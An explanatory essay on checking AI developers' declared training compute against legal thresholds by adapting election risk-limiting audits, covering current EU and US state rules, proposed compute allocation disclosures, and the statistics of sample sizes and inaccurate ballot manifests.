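# Checking Declared AI Training Compute by Sampling: How Accurate a Declaration Must Be for a Risk-Limiting Guarantee

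## What AI developers declare about training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform to train an AI model. The European Union, California and New York have each set a training compute threshold in law, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on extra duties. Developers count their own compute. Whether a developer reports a total or reports nothing because it places its model below the threshold, the regulator usually has no second count to check against. Election officials have a similar problem when machines count votes, and some of them use a risk-limiting audit to address it. They examine a random sample of paper ballots and confirm the result only if the sample keeps the chance of accepting a wrong winner below a limit set beforehand. A sample of compute records might support the same kind of guarantee, but how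 far it can do so depends first on what developers declare and to whom.

### Operations, chips and clusters

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Developers run these operations on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or processors designed only for AI. Training compute is an amount of FLOP, and is easy to confuse with a chip's performance, which is a rate in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance then corresponds to the car's speed. The amounts are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

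A single chip would take too long to finish such a job, so developers link many chips into a cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest clusters contain more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. It also found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months.

Chips in a cluster do not run at their peak rate all the time, because they wait for data and for each other, and they stop when something breaks. Utilisation is the share of the peak that they achieve in practice, and it has a large effect on the total. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, trains one model for 30 days. At full speed it would perform about 2.6×10^26 operations. The total is 1.04×10^26 at 40% utilisation and 7.8×10^25 at 30%, so a change in utilisation alone can move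 the total from above 10^26 to below it.

Total training compute can also be estimated from the model's architecture and the quantity of training data, which together determine roughly how many operations the training needs. Our World in Data's *AI training computation*, a public dataset, uses this method where enough information exists, because an outsider who starts from the hardware usually has to assume a figure for utilisation. Some sources count a combined multiplication and addition as one operation, and the dataset converts each of these into two FLOP.

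### Why rules use a compute total

Training compute can help a regulator identify the most capable models before they are finished. Measuring capability directly would be ideal, but it requires a finished model and good tests. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that a developer can estimate total compute before development and knows it before release. The total also tracks cost, so a high threshold covers companies with large budgets and excludes most universities and small firms. It tracks capability too, because experiments have repeatedly found that models improve in a fairly regular way as developers train them with more compute.

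Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check the figure, and that a company renting out chips might be able to do so without access to a developer's proprietary information. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. Neither statement gives the probability that a check would catch a false total.

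The link between training compute and capability is the weaker part of the case. Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and newer models gain much of their ability from reasoning at the time of use, which a count of training operations leaves out. Erben and colleagues accept that the correlation has weakened and recommend thresholds mainly for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat a threshold as a filter that should trigger a closer look. This weakness matters less for an audit, because the legal duty depends on the amount of compute, however well that amount predicts danger.

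### What the law asks for

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The thresholds now in law come from the European Union and two US states.

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of these thresholds and the only explicit duty to notify. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it, and must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. If the Commission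 learns of an unreported model with systemic risk, it may designate the model as posing systemic risk without a notification.

This procedure produces declarations only from developers that put their models above the threshold. A developer that puts its model at 9×10^24 FLOP sends no notification, even if that figure is understated. Some record should still exist. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption, and must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of free and open-source models below the threshold may be exempt. An auditor looking for understatement would therefore often start from documentation that the AI Office has to request.

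The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, including the power to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union regulation that amended the AI Act in 2026, changes Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so the threshold and the notification procedure remain the same.

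California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total for one model can therefore include many separate jobs, run months apart on different clusters. Developers still lack an agreed method for deciding which activities to count, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) aims to provide. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists no duty to file a compute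 total. Developers determine for themselves whether the law applies, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from those that do not comply.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The original text combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Compute also matters less than it did, because revenue now determines which companies are "large frontier developers" with additional obligations, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency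 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the broad authority of the state's Department of Financial Services to write rules under the Act. The department could conceivably use that authority to ask for compute figures later.

The public sees very little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and named training compute among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. By December 2026, no company had published a total for any of the leading models on the timeline in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026). Outside researchers had no estimate for half of the models in the wider dataset, and their other estimates could be wrong by a factor of up to 30. With that much uncertainty, an estimate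 of 8×10^25 is compatible with a true total anywhere from about 3×10^24 to 2.4×10^27, so it cannot establish whether a model is above or below 10^26.

### A proposal for verified allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a different kind of declaration in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between uses, and third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. The group wants leading companies to slow the development of more capable AI, which it calls pacing, and argues that nobody can trust a promise to slow down without knowing how a company is using its chips.

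*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for its compute. The company first logs every workload in a database, with the GPU-hours used, the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the workloads into those that advance capabilities and those that do not, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle. In the paper's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and development, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but its output feeds back into training.

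The company would publish such a breakdown about every two weeks, together with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random with probability proportional to their compute. Dean and Larsen suggest placing the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then moving it as soon as possible to a channel that carries real liability, such as financial reporting.

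Larsen and Dean do not consider the basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. That figure is a projection for a system that nobody has built. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

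### A total, a split and an inventory

The laws and the proposal concern different declarations, and a check on one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

| Declaration | What it covers | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | All the training that went into one model | FLOP | 8×10^25 FLOP for a named model |
| Split | A company's compute over a period, by use | Share of GPU-hours | 64% for capabilities research over two weeks |
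| Inventory | The chips and clusters available, and their hours of use | Chips and hours | 100,000 chips at one site for 30 days |

A correct split does not give the total for a model. The 64% in Dean and Larsen's example could include one enormous training run or thousands of small experiments, and converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires a utilisation figure. A correct inventory is even less informative. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025 and used roughly half of it for research and training. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip and 40% utilisation, that half could perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half days. At this scale, a company's capacity to cross a threshold is almost no evidence of whether a given model crossed it.

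The other two declarations depend more on the inventory than it does on them, because a false inventory can make both of them wrong. Suppose a company declares 100 units of compute and truthfully shows that 20 of them go to capabilities research. If it has another 10 undeclared units and uses them all for capabilities research, the real share is 30 out of 110, or 27%. Lifland therefore divides verification into two tasks: auditors must confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and they must establish that no other compute is in use. Erben and colleagues make a similar distinction for training runs, between verifying the declared amount and verifying that no run has gone undeclared. A random sample from a company's records bears directly on only the first task, because it cannot include a chip that is missing from the list.

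### The declaration as a claim to test

In a risk-limiting audit of training compute, the auditor would presume that the declaration is wrong, meaning that the true total is above the threshold, and would accept the declaration only once the evidence made that unlikely. Weak evidence would therefore leave the declaration unconfirmed. If the auditor instead trusted the declared total and looked for signs that it was false, a superficial inspection would find few such signs, so more declarations would pass when the auditor did less work. There appears to be no published version of this test for training compute, and the one described here is adapted from election audits.

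"Wrong" has a narrow meaning in this test. What counts is whether the error changes the decision, and the quantity that separates harmless errors from serious ones is the decision margin:

decision margin = threshold − declared total

Suppose a developer declares 8×10^25 FLOP against a threshold of 10^26. The decision margin is 2×10^25 FLOP, or 25% of the declared total. If the true total is 9.5×10^25, the developer has understated it considerably, but the model is below the threshold and exempting it is still correct. If the true total is 1.05×10^26, the error exceeds the margin and the regulator has exempted a model that the law covers. A mistake about utilisation could cause such an error even if the developer reported its chips and hours correctly. A developer that assumed 30% utilisation when its chips had achieved 40% would declare 8×10^25 for a true total of 1.07×10^26.

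The margin depends on both the declared total and the threshold. The same model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by a factor of eight, so its developer would have to notify even if it had understated the total. A declared total of 9.9×10^25 FLOP is only 10^24 FLOP below a threshold of 10^26, so an error of little more than 1% would reverse the outcome.

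## How a risk-limiting audit of an election works

Election auditors also work from a margin, which is the reported winner's lead over the runner-up, usually expressed as a share of the ballots cast. In November 2026 Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that it covered a US Senate race with a reported lead of about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026), which reprints the state's announcement, reports that 16 other states have similar audits.

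### From paper ballots to a decision

An audit tests a reported outcome, usually from a machine count, against paper ballots that record what voters chose. Officials also need a ballot manifest, which lists the batches of ballots and the number in each, so that they can match every random number to one paper ballot. In an example from *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2018), the number 17,256 corresponds to the 142nd ballot in the 89th batch. If the manifest is wrong, some ballots may have no chance of being selected.

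Officials then draw the sample in public. In Texas they rolled 20 ten-sided dice to produce a seed, a starting number from which an algorithm generates the list of ballots to pull. If officials publish the algorithm, anyone with the seed and the manifest can reproduce the list. Pennsylvania officials also rolled dice for a seed in 2022 (Walker, 2026, *Here’s how we know the election results will be accurate*). Appel and Stark (2020) argue in *Evidence-Based Elections* that officials must publish the tally for a group of ballots before anyone can know whether the audit will include it. Otherwise, someone who knew the sample in advance could limit tampering to groups the audit would skip.

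People retrieve the selected ballots, read the votes by eye and enter them into a statistical test. The test produces a P-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing a sample this favourable to the reported winner if that candidate had really lost. Once the P-value is at or below the risk limit, the auditors stop and the outcome stands. Otherwise they draw more ballots and test again, using a method that accounts for the repeated testing.

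If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the auditors count every ballot by hand, and the result replaces the reported outcome if the two differ. *Stylish Risk-Limiting Audits in Practice* (Glazer, Spertus and Stark, 2023) explains that they can also go straight to a full count when the sample suggests that the outcome is wrong. The full count identifies the true winner, so the sample never has to. An auditor of training compute may have no equivalent of a full count.

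### What the risk limit guarantees

The guarantee has two parts, according to Stark, in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*. If the reported outcome is right, the audit will not change it. If the reported outcome is wrong, the audit will correct it with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the risk limit. In symbols:

P(the audit leaves the outcome in place, given that the outcome is wrong) ≤ α

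An audit with a risk limit of 5% has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. A full hand count has a risk limit of zero.

If a reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming it. The probability that a confirmed outcome is wrong also depends on how often reported outcomes are wrong. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 contests have wrong reported outcomes. On average, audits confirm at most 5 of those 100, along with the 9,900 correct ones, so at most about 1 in 2,000 confirmed outcomes is wrong. If half of all reported outcomes were wrong, the figure could be as high as 1 in 21.

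The risk limit holds whether the count is wrong by accident or through deliberate manipulation, because the probability comes entirely from the auditors' own random choices. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, model the audit as a game against an adversary who can inspect the ballots and then falsify the machine records in whatever pattern is hardest to catch. The adversary must commit to those records before the auditors draw the sample.

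In this guarantee, "outcome" means who won, not the exact vote count. The Texas tally could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of votes and the audit would still be right to confirm the winner. Confirming the winner also does not rule out fraud. Someone may have altered too few votes to change the result, and neither a person nor a machine reading a ballot can tell whether the voter was eligible. The guarantee applies only to the contest that was audited. Glazer and colleagues criticise Georgia officials for presenting the audit of a single contest as evidence that the whole voting system had worked.

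### How many clean draws are enough

The simplest version of the calculation applies when every sampled ballot matches its machine record. Let p be the smallest share of records that would have to be wrong for the outcome to be wrong. If the outcome is wrong, a single random draw misses all the wrong records with a probability of at most 1 − p, and n independent draws miss them with a probability of at most

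(1 − p)^n

The auditors need this to be no larger than the risk limit. For a limit of 5%, n has to be about 3/p.

The value of p comes from the margin. Stark uses the example of a contest between Alice, the reported winner, and Bob. A vote for Alice counts as +1, a vote for Bob as −1 and anything else as 0. The overstatement on a ballot is the machine's score minus the human reader's score. It is at most 2, when the machine recorded a vote for Alice and the paper shows a vote for Bob. Alice really won if the overstatements add up to less than her reported margin. The outcome can therefore be wrong only if the number of ballots with errors is at least half the margin.

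In an election with 100,000 ballots and a margin of 1%, or 1,000 votes, at least 500 ballots must be wrong if Alice did not win, so p is 0.5%. The auditors need 598 clean draws, because 0.995^598 is just under 0.05. With 10 million ballots and the same percentage margin, they would still need 598.

With a lead of 12 points, a wrong outcome would require errors on about 6% of ballots. If errors were that common, 49 ballots drawn at random from across the state would all be correct less than 5% of the time. This answers one objection to the Texas audit, from the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan. Radcliffe quotes her calling the audit "worse than useless" and complaining that it covered only a fraction of the votes. Logan also wanted officials to verify voters' citizenship, a separate matter that reading the ballots cannot settle.

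A sample can contain errors even when the right candidate won. In their simulations, Fuller and colleagues assume that machines overstate the winner's lead by one vote on 0.1% of ballots and by two votes on 0.01%. At those rates, 598 draws would include at least one overstatement almost half the time. If auditors required a perfect sample, all of those contests would go to a full hand count. Practical tests therefore tolerate some errors. Each overstatement raises the P-value and each matching ballot lowers it. The auditors keep drawing until the matches outweigh the errors or they decide to count every ballot.

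Tolerating errors in the sample requires drawing more ballots. For a 5% risk limit, Appel and Stark give a rule of thumb of about 7 divided by the margin, or 700 ballots at a margin of 1%, if the sample contains no errors. Fuller and colleagues, who allow for errors and want a 90% chance of finishing in one round, calculate 1,020.

### Comparison, polling and batches

The calculation above describes a ballot comparison audit, in which auditors check individual ballots against the machine's record of the same ballots. A ballot polling audit uses no machine records beyond the reported result. The auditors draw ballots at random, count the votes on them and check whether the reported winner leads by enough to confirm the result.

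Polling needs far more ballots because each one says much less about the outcome. In a close race almost half of the sampled ballots show votes for the loser, even when the count is perfect. Score the ballots +1 and −1 as before. If the reported margin m is correct, the average score across all ballots is m; if the outcome is wrong, the average is zero or less. The average of n sampled ballots typically strays from the true figure by about 1/√n, which is its standard error. In the formula that Fuller and colleagues use, m must be about 2.98 standard errors: 1.70 to keep the risk down to 5%, and 1.28 to give a 90% chance of finishing in the first round. Setting m equal to 2.98/√n gives

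n ≈ 8.9/m²

or about 89,000 ballots at a margin of 1%. Halving the margin quadruples the sample. In a comparison audit, n is proportional to 1/p, and p is half the margin, so halving the margin roughly doubles the sample.

Fuller and colleagues report these sample sizes for a 5% risk limit and an accurate manifest:

| Margin | Ballot comparison | Ballot polling |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 263 | 10,000 |
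| 2% | 395 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 1,020 | 89,000 |
| 0.5% | 2,537 | 354,000 |

The comparison figures grow somewhat faster than 1/m at the smallest margins, probably because a fixed rate of machine error takes up a larger share of a small margin. The choice of method matters less at wide margins. For a 2018 primary in California with a margin of 8.76%, Appel and Stark calculated that a comparison audit would have needed about 80 ballots and a polling audit about 443. They estimate that retrieving a ballot and transcribing two or three contests takes two minutes. At that pace, the sample for a 1% margin would take 34 hours in a comparison audit and almost 3,000 hours in a polling audit.

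Many election offices cannot use ballot comparison because it requires a machine record for every ballot and a way to find the matching sheet of paper, and voting equipment often provides neither. Scanners that voters feed themselves are designed to scramble the order of the ballots to protect secrecy. Some offices therefore use batch comparison, in which they select whole batches, such as precincts, count them by hand and compare the subtotals with the machine's. The number of batches required depends on the margin and hardly at all on batch size, so most of the reading in large batches adds little evidence. Appel and Stark point out that using batches of 500 ballots therefore means reading about 500 times as many ballots as in a ballot comparison audit. Georgia used batch comparison for the 2024 presidential race, which had a margin of 2.2%, and its auditors examined 753,651 ballots.

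The workload also depends on which ballots auditors sample from. They must measure the margin as a share of all ballots in the pool, including those that don't list the contest, so a local race can have a tiny margin even if the winner took most of the votes. Orange County, California, had 181 contests in 2020. Glazer and colleagues found that auditing all of them with a sample from the entire pool would have required a hand count of all 3,094,308 ballot cards, the separate sheets that make up a ballot. When they drew for each contest only from the cards that listed it, the estimated sample fell to about 20,100 cards.

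### Why the paper has to be trustworthy

All of these calculations treat the paper ballots as the correct record of the votes. This follows the principle of software independence, which the cryptographer Ronald Rivest helped to define. It requires that an undetected fault in the voting software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. Hand-marked paper ballots meet this standard because voters make the record themselves and people can read it without the machine. Appel and Stark reject audits that rely on the voting system's own electronic records, including scanned images of ballots, and compare such audits to "asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty".

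Even with paper ballots, an audit can miss altered votes. Some voters choose candidates on a touchscreen, and the machine prints the ballot. Appel and Stark cite an experiment in which such machines deliberately misprinted one vote on every ballot and only 7% of voters noticed. At that rate, a hacked machine that tried to change 5% of the votes would succeed in changing 4.65%, and about 1 voter in 285 would complain. Officials would be unlikely to cancel an election over so few complaints, which might be mistaken or dishonest. A later audit would compare the machine count with paper that the same machine had falsified, and the two would agree.

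Before relying on the ballots, officials therefore need a compliance audit, which checks that the evidence is complete and that nobody has tampered with it. Appel and Stark list the main steps. Officials check that the number of ballots sent to polling places equals the number cast, spoiled and unused, and that no polling place returned more ballots than voters signed for. They take these counts from the physical paper so that the check does not depend on the voting system. They also review decisions about voters' eligibility, compare the numbers on tamper-evident seals with the records, and examine custody logs and surveillance video. One critic of the Texas audit, the podcaster Joe Oltmann, demanded a full hand count and the publication of every chain-of-custody record. If the evidence is strong, the sample makes a full hand count unnecessary, but officials still need the custody records.

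The risk limit also does not cover a failure at this stage. A limit of 5% bounds the chance of an unlucky draw from the ballots in storage, whether or not those are the ballots voters cast. Bañuelos and Stark therefore call a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" unless there is strong evidence that the paper trail is accurate. If someone has replaced enough ballots, the audit could even overturn a correct result, because the sample will disagree with an accurate machine count and lead to a full hand count that includes the false ballots.

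## Why the list of ballots must be accurate to within the margin

Custody records can show that the paper ballots are genuine, but auditors also need a ballot manifest to sample them fairly. The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that every ballot has the same chance of selection on every draw. A manifest with the wrong batch sizes breaks that assumption, and Fuller and colleagues show that errors about as large as the margin are enough to void the risk limit. An audit of training compute would have the same weakness if its inventory of chips were wrong.

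### How the manifest sets each ballot's chance

Auditors often draw a ballot in two steps. They choose a batch with a probability proportional to its listed size, and then choose a ballot at random from that batch. Suppose the manifest lists m ballots for a batch, out of M ballots in total, and the batch really holds n. Each ballot in the batch then has a chance of

(m / M) × (1 / n)

If the manifest is right, m equals n and the two cancel, so every ballot in the election has the same chance of selection, 1/M. If the manifest lists 1,000 ballots for a batch that holds 1,100, each ballot in that batch is about 9% less likely to be selected than it should be.

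Errors in the manifest have a more abrupt effect when auditors number the ballots and look for an exact position in a batch. If the manifest lists 1,000 ballots and the batch holds 1,100, no random number corresponds to the last 100, so the auditors can never select them. If the batch holds only 900, some random numbers correspond to ballots that don't exist, which Bañuelos and Stark call phantoms.

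### How a losing candidate can pass the audit

Fuller and colleagues illustrate the danger with an election of 100 ballots in two batches. The first batch contains 49 ballots, all for W, the reported winner. The second contains 51 ballots, all for L. L has therefore won by two votes, or 2%.

Suppose the manifest gives the batch sizes as 51 and 49 instead of 49 and 51, and the auditors use ballot polling. They now go to the W batch on 51% of draws. If a W ballot scores +1 and an L ballot −1, the average score in the sample tends towards +0.02, when the true average is −0.02. W therefore appears to have won by 2% when it lost by 2%, even though no ballot was altered and the auditors read every one correctly. A larger sample makes the auditors more certain of the wrong figure. In a big election with the same proportions, a polling audit planned for a 2% margin would draw about 22,000 ballots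 and have a 90% chance of confirming W in the first round, when the risk limit was supposed to keep that chance to 5%.

The false batch sizes in this example are only about 4% away from the true ones, but they have a large effect because each batch is unanimous. If both batches contained the same mix of votes, it would not matter how often the auditors visited each one. The paper's general bound is that the average score can move by at most twice the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the listed and true shares of each batch. Here the distance is 0.02 and the score moves by 0.04, the largest shift possible. Real batches are less extreme, but in Connecticut's 2024 presidential vote, 26% of batches had a margin that differed by 30% from the statewide one.

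A ballot comparison audit fails in another way. Suppose the machine's records cover all 49 W ballots but only 47 of the 51 L ballots, and the manifest lists the L batch as 47 ballots. W now leads by 2 votes out of 96, or 2.1%. The auditors draw from the 96 records, find the matching ballot each time and see no discrepancy. Even if they checked all 96, they would confirm the wrong winner, because the four missing ballots have no records to draw. The batches need not be unanimous, since someone could leave L ballots out of any batch. Adding false records would not help a cheat here, because a record without a ballot counts against the reported winner when the auditors draw it.

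If auditors sample the paper ballots instead of the records, they can find ballots that have no record, but they will miss invented records. Fuller and colleagues propose a method of this kind, direct ballot selection, for scanners that scramble the order of ballots. Auditors pick a physical ballot at random, read the identifier printed on it and look up the machine's record. Suppose the machine has correct records for all 100 ballots and four invented records for W, so that W leads in the records by 53 to 51, or 1.9%. Every ballot the auditors pick will match its record, and they will never come across the invented ones.

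Making the outcome wrong takes more hidden ballots than altered records, because an altered record can move the lead by two votes and a hidden ballot by only one. In the earlier example with 100,000 ballots and a lead of 1,000, the outcome could be wrong if 500 records were altered, but it would take 1,000 hidden ballots, or 1% of the list, the same as the margin. Almost 600 random draws would probably expose the altered records, but no amount of sampling would expose the hidden ballots, because they aren't on the list.

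### Auditing with a wrong list, or without one

A risk limit can hold even when the manifest is inaccurate, as two methods from the election literature show.

The first method needs no manifest. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) propose that officials in effect toss a biased coin for each ballot and examine the ballot if the coin lands heads. If the coin has a 1% chance of heads, every ballot has a 1% chance of selection, whichever batch it is in and however many ballots there are, so wrong batch sizes cannot distort the sample. In practice, officials skip a random number of ballots, generated by software, before each one they examine. Poll workers can do this separately at each polling place on election night, before anyone knows the margin.

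If the sample doesn't confirm the result, officials go through the ballots again with new coin tosses. Ottoboni and colleagues estimate that, if the reported results of the 2016 presidential election were right, a 1% sample would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the outcome in 42 states, with a risk limit of 5%. But the sample can be much larger than necessary. In a state with 16 million ballots, a 1% sample is 160,000 ballots, while an ordinary polling audit at a 3% margin needs about 10,000.

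Tossing a coin for each ballot to decide whether to sample it removes the need to count the ballots in advance. Officials must still be able to reach every ballot and have evidence that they have found them all, because ballots in an overlooked box have no chance of being sampled.

The second method uses the manifest but allows it to be wrong. Bañuelos and Stark require only a trusted upper limit on the number of ballots cast. In one of their examples, the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and officials are sure there are no more than 24,000. The auditors draw random numbers from 1 to 24,000. If a number is 22,371 or lower, they look for the ballot in the position the manifest gives. If there is no ballot there, or if the number is above 22,371, they record the worst possible result for the reported winner. This is an overstatement of two votes in a comparison audit, and a valid vote for every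 losing candidate in a polling audit, even if the election rules would not allow such a ballot.

The risk limit still holds if the manifest has the right total number of ballots but the wrong batch sizes. For every ballot that the numbering misses in one batch, there is an empty position in another. If each missed ballot were moved into one of these positions, every ballot would have an equal chance of selection, as with a perfect manifest. The auditors do not know which votes the moved ballots contain, so they assume the worst, which makes the P-value at least as high as the real votes would. The chance of confirming a wrong outcome is therefore no higher than with a perfect manifest.

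If the upper limit is larger than the true number of ballots, the extra numbers correspond to ballots that do not exist. The auditors count these against the reported winner too. This can only make a wrong confirmation less likely, but it makes the auditors examine more ballots when the outcome is right.

The method corrects for both false manifests described earlier. With batch sizes of 51 and 49, the last two positions in the W batch are empty, and two of the L ballots have no number. On average, 49% of draws produce a W ballot, 49% an L ballot and 2% an empty position, which counts as a vote for L, so the average score is −0.02, matching the true result. In the comparison audit with 96 records, suppose officials know from the poll books that 100 people voted, so they draw numbers from 1 to 100. On average, 4% of draws point to a ballot that is not on the list. Each of these counts as a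 two-vote overstatement, which adds an average of 0.08 per draw. That is far more than W's reported lead of 0.02, so the audit would not confirm W.

*SOBA* (2011), an earlier auditing method, uses a similar idea. It counts a record that matches no ballot as an overstatement of up to two votes, but assumes that there are as many records as ballots. Replacing that assumption with an upper limit made the idea more widely useful. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) reports that nobody had implemented the resulting method before the software it describes, which San Francisco tried in a pilot audit in November 2019.

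*MERGE* (Adida, Caron and colleagues, 2024) applies a worst-case assumption to the ballots of military voters overseas, which often arrive late. In the proposed system, a voter's electronic record arrives quickly and goes into the preliminary count, and the paper ballot follows by post. If the auditors select a vote whose paper ballot has not arrived, they assume the worst about it. Adida and colleagues acknowledge that if many ballots are late, the audit may end in a full recount that officials could have avoided by leaving those votes out from the start.

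### When the unlisted ballots could change the outcome

In the example with 22,371 listed ballots, up to 1,629 ballots could be missing from the manifest. Suppose the reported winner leads by 1,000 votes. The reported outcome is wrong if all 1,629 ballots exist and are for the loser, but it may be right if none exist. The listed ballots are the same in either case, so the auditors cannot tell which case they are in by sampling from the list.

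Bañuelos and Stark's method still limits the risk here, but only because it leads to a full hand count instead of confirming the outcome. Even that count gives the wrong answer if nobody finds the missing ballots. They therefore recommend an investigation and a complete check of the manifest whenever the unlisted ballots could change the outcome. If there is no upper limit, or only a very loose one, they doubt any method would help.

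The number of registered voters is a safe but loose upper limit on the number of ballots. If 60% of them voted, the limit is two-thirds higher than the number of ballots, and a sample could confirm only a landslide. Signatures in the poll books and a count of used and unused ballot papers give much tighter limits. Adida and colleagues add that the count must not come from the scanners under audit. In the example with four hidden ballots, the scanner would have reported a total of 96, and the list would have seemed complete. A manifest can also list more ballots than people could have cast. Bañuelos and Stark treat this as evidence of ballot-box stuffing or another serious fault, which calls for an investigation rather than a statistical correction.

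Their method can also fail to confirm a result that the unlisted ballots could not have changed. In the same example, 6.8% of the random numbers are above 22,371. Each counts as a two-vote overstatement, so together they add an average of almost 0.14 votes per draw. The winner's lead per ballot has to be larger than this, which means a total lead of more than 3,258 votes, even if every ballot the auditors find is correct. With a lead of 2,500, the 1,629 unlisted ballots could not have changed the winner, but the audit would still probably end in a full count.

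This happens because counting a ballot that is missing from the machine's records as a two-vote error overstates the possible error. The machine recorded no vote for the winner on it, so at worst it holds one uncounted vote for the loser. In their simulations of comparison audits, Fuller and colleagues found that an older procedure that counted two votes of error for each missing ballot worked only when the possible gap in the list was less than a fifth of the margin. The standard statistical test is designed for rare discrepancies, and counting missing ballots this way made discrepancies common.

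Fuller and colleagues instead subtract one vote from the margin for each ballot that could be missing, then test the smaller margin on the listed ballots alone. This works whenever the number of ballots that could be missing is smaller than the original margin. Bañuelos and Stark had considered adjusting the margin and rejected it as needlessly conservative, but the simulations suggest otherwise for comparison audits.

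### Checking a precise list against a rough one

Election officials often have two imperfect sources for the number of ballots in each batch. The voting machines report exact numbers, but the audit is supposed to work even if the machines are wrong. Officials can also weigh the ballots or measure the height of the stacks, which is independent of the machines but gives only a rough figure. Counting every ballot by hand would be precise and independent, but in a large election it would take far longer than the audit itself. The test that Fuller and colleagues published in 2026 checks the machines' numbers against the rough figures and adds a hand count of a few batches.

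The auditors first compare the machine's figure for each batch with the rough figure. In the main version of the test, the rough figure must be within about 4.9% of the true size, and the machine's figure must be within about 4.9% of the rough one. Because the two errors compound, the declared size of a batch that passes is within 10% of its true size. For example, if officials estimate from a batch's weight that it holds 1,000 ballots, the machine must have reported between 954 and 1,048.

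An error of 10% is still much too large for a contest with a 3% margin, but the comparison is essential because it rules out a large batch with a tiny declared size. If a machine reported 10 ballots for a batch of 10,000, auditors who sampled batches by declared size would almost never select it. The rough list must also cover every batch, because the test will miss any batch that is absent from both lists.

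Next, the auditors draw batches at random, with probabilities proportional to their declared sizes, and count the ballots in each selected batch by hand. The true and declared sizes must agree very closely, and for a batch of 100 they must be identical. If any selected batch fails this check, the audit is inconclusive.

The number of batches follows from the same reasoning as the number of clean ballot draws. Let p* be the share of declared ballots in inaccurate batches that would be too much for the audit to tolerate. If the true share is at least p*, k draws miss all of these batches with a probability of at most

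(1 − p*)^k ≤ e^(−kp*)

The auditors choose k so that the right-hand side equals α, the chance of error that they allow for this stage:

k = ln(1/α) / p*

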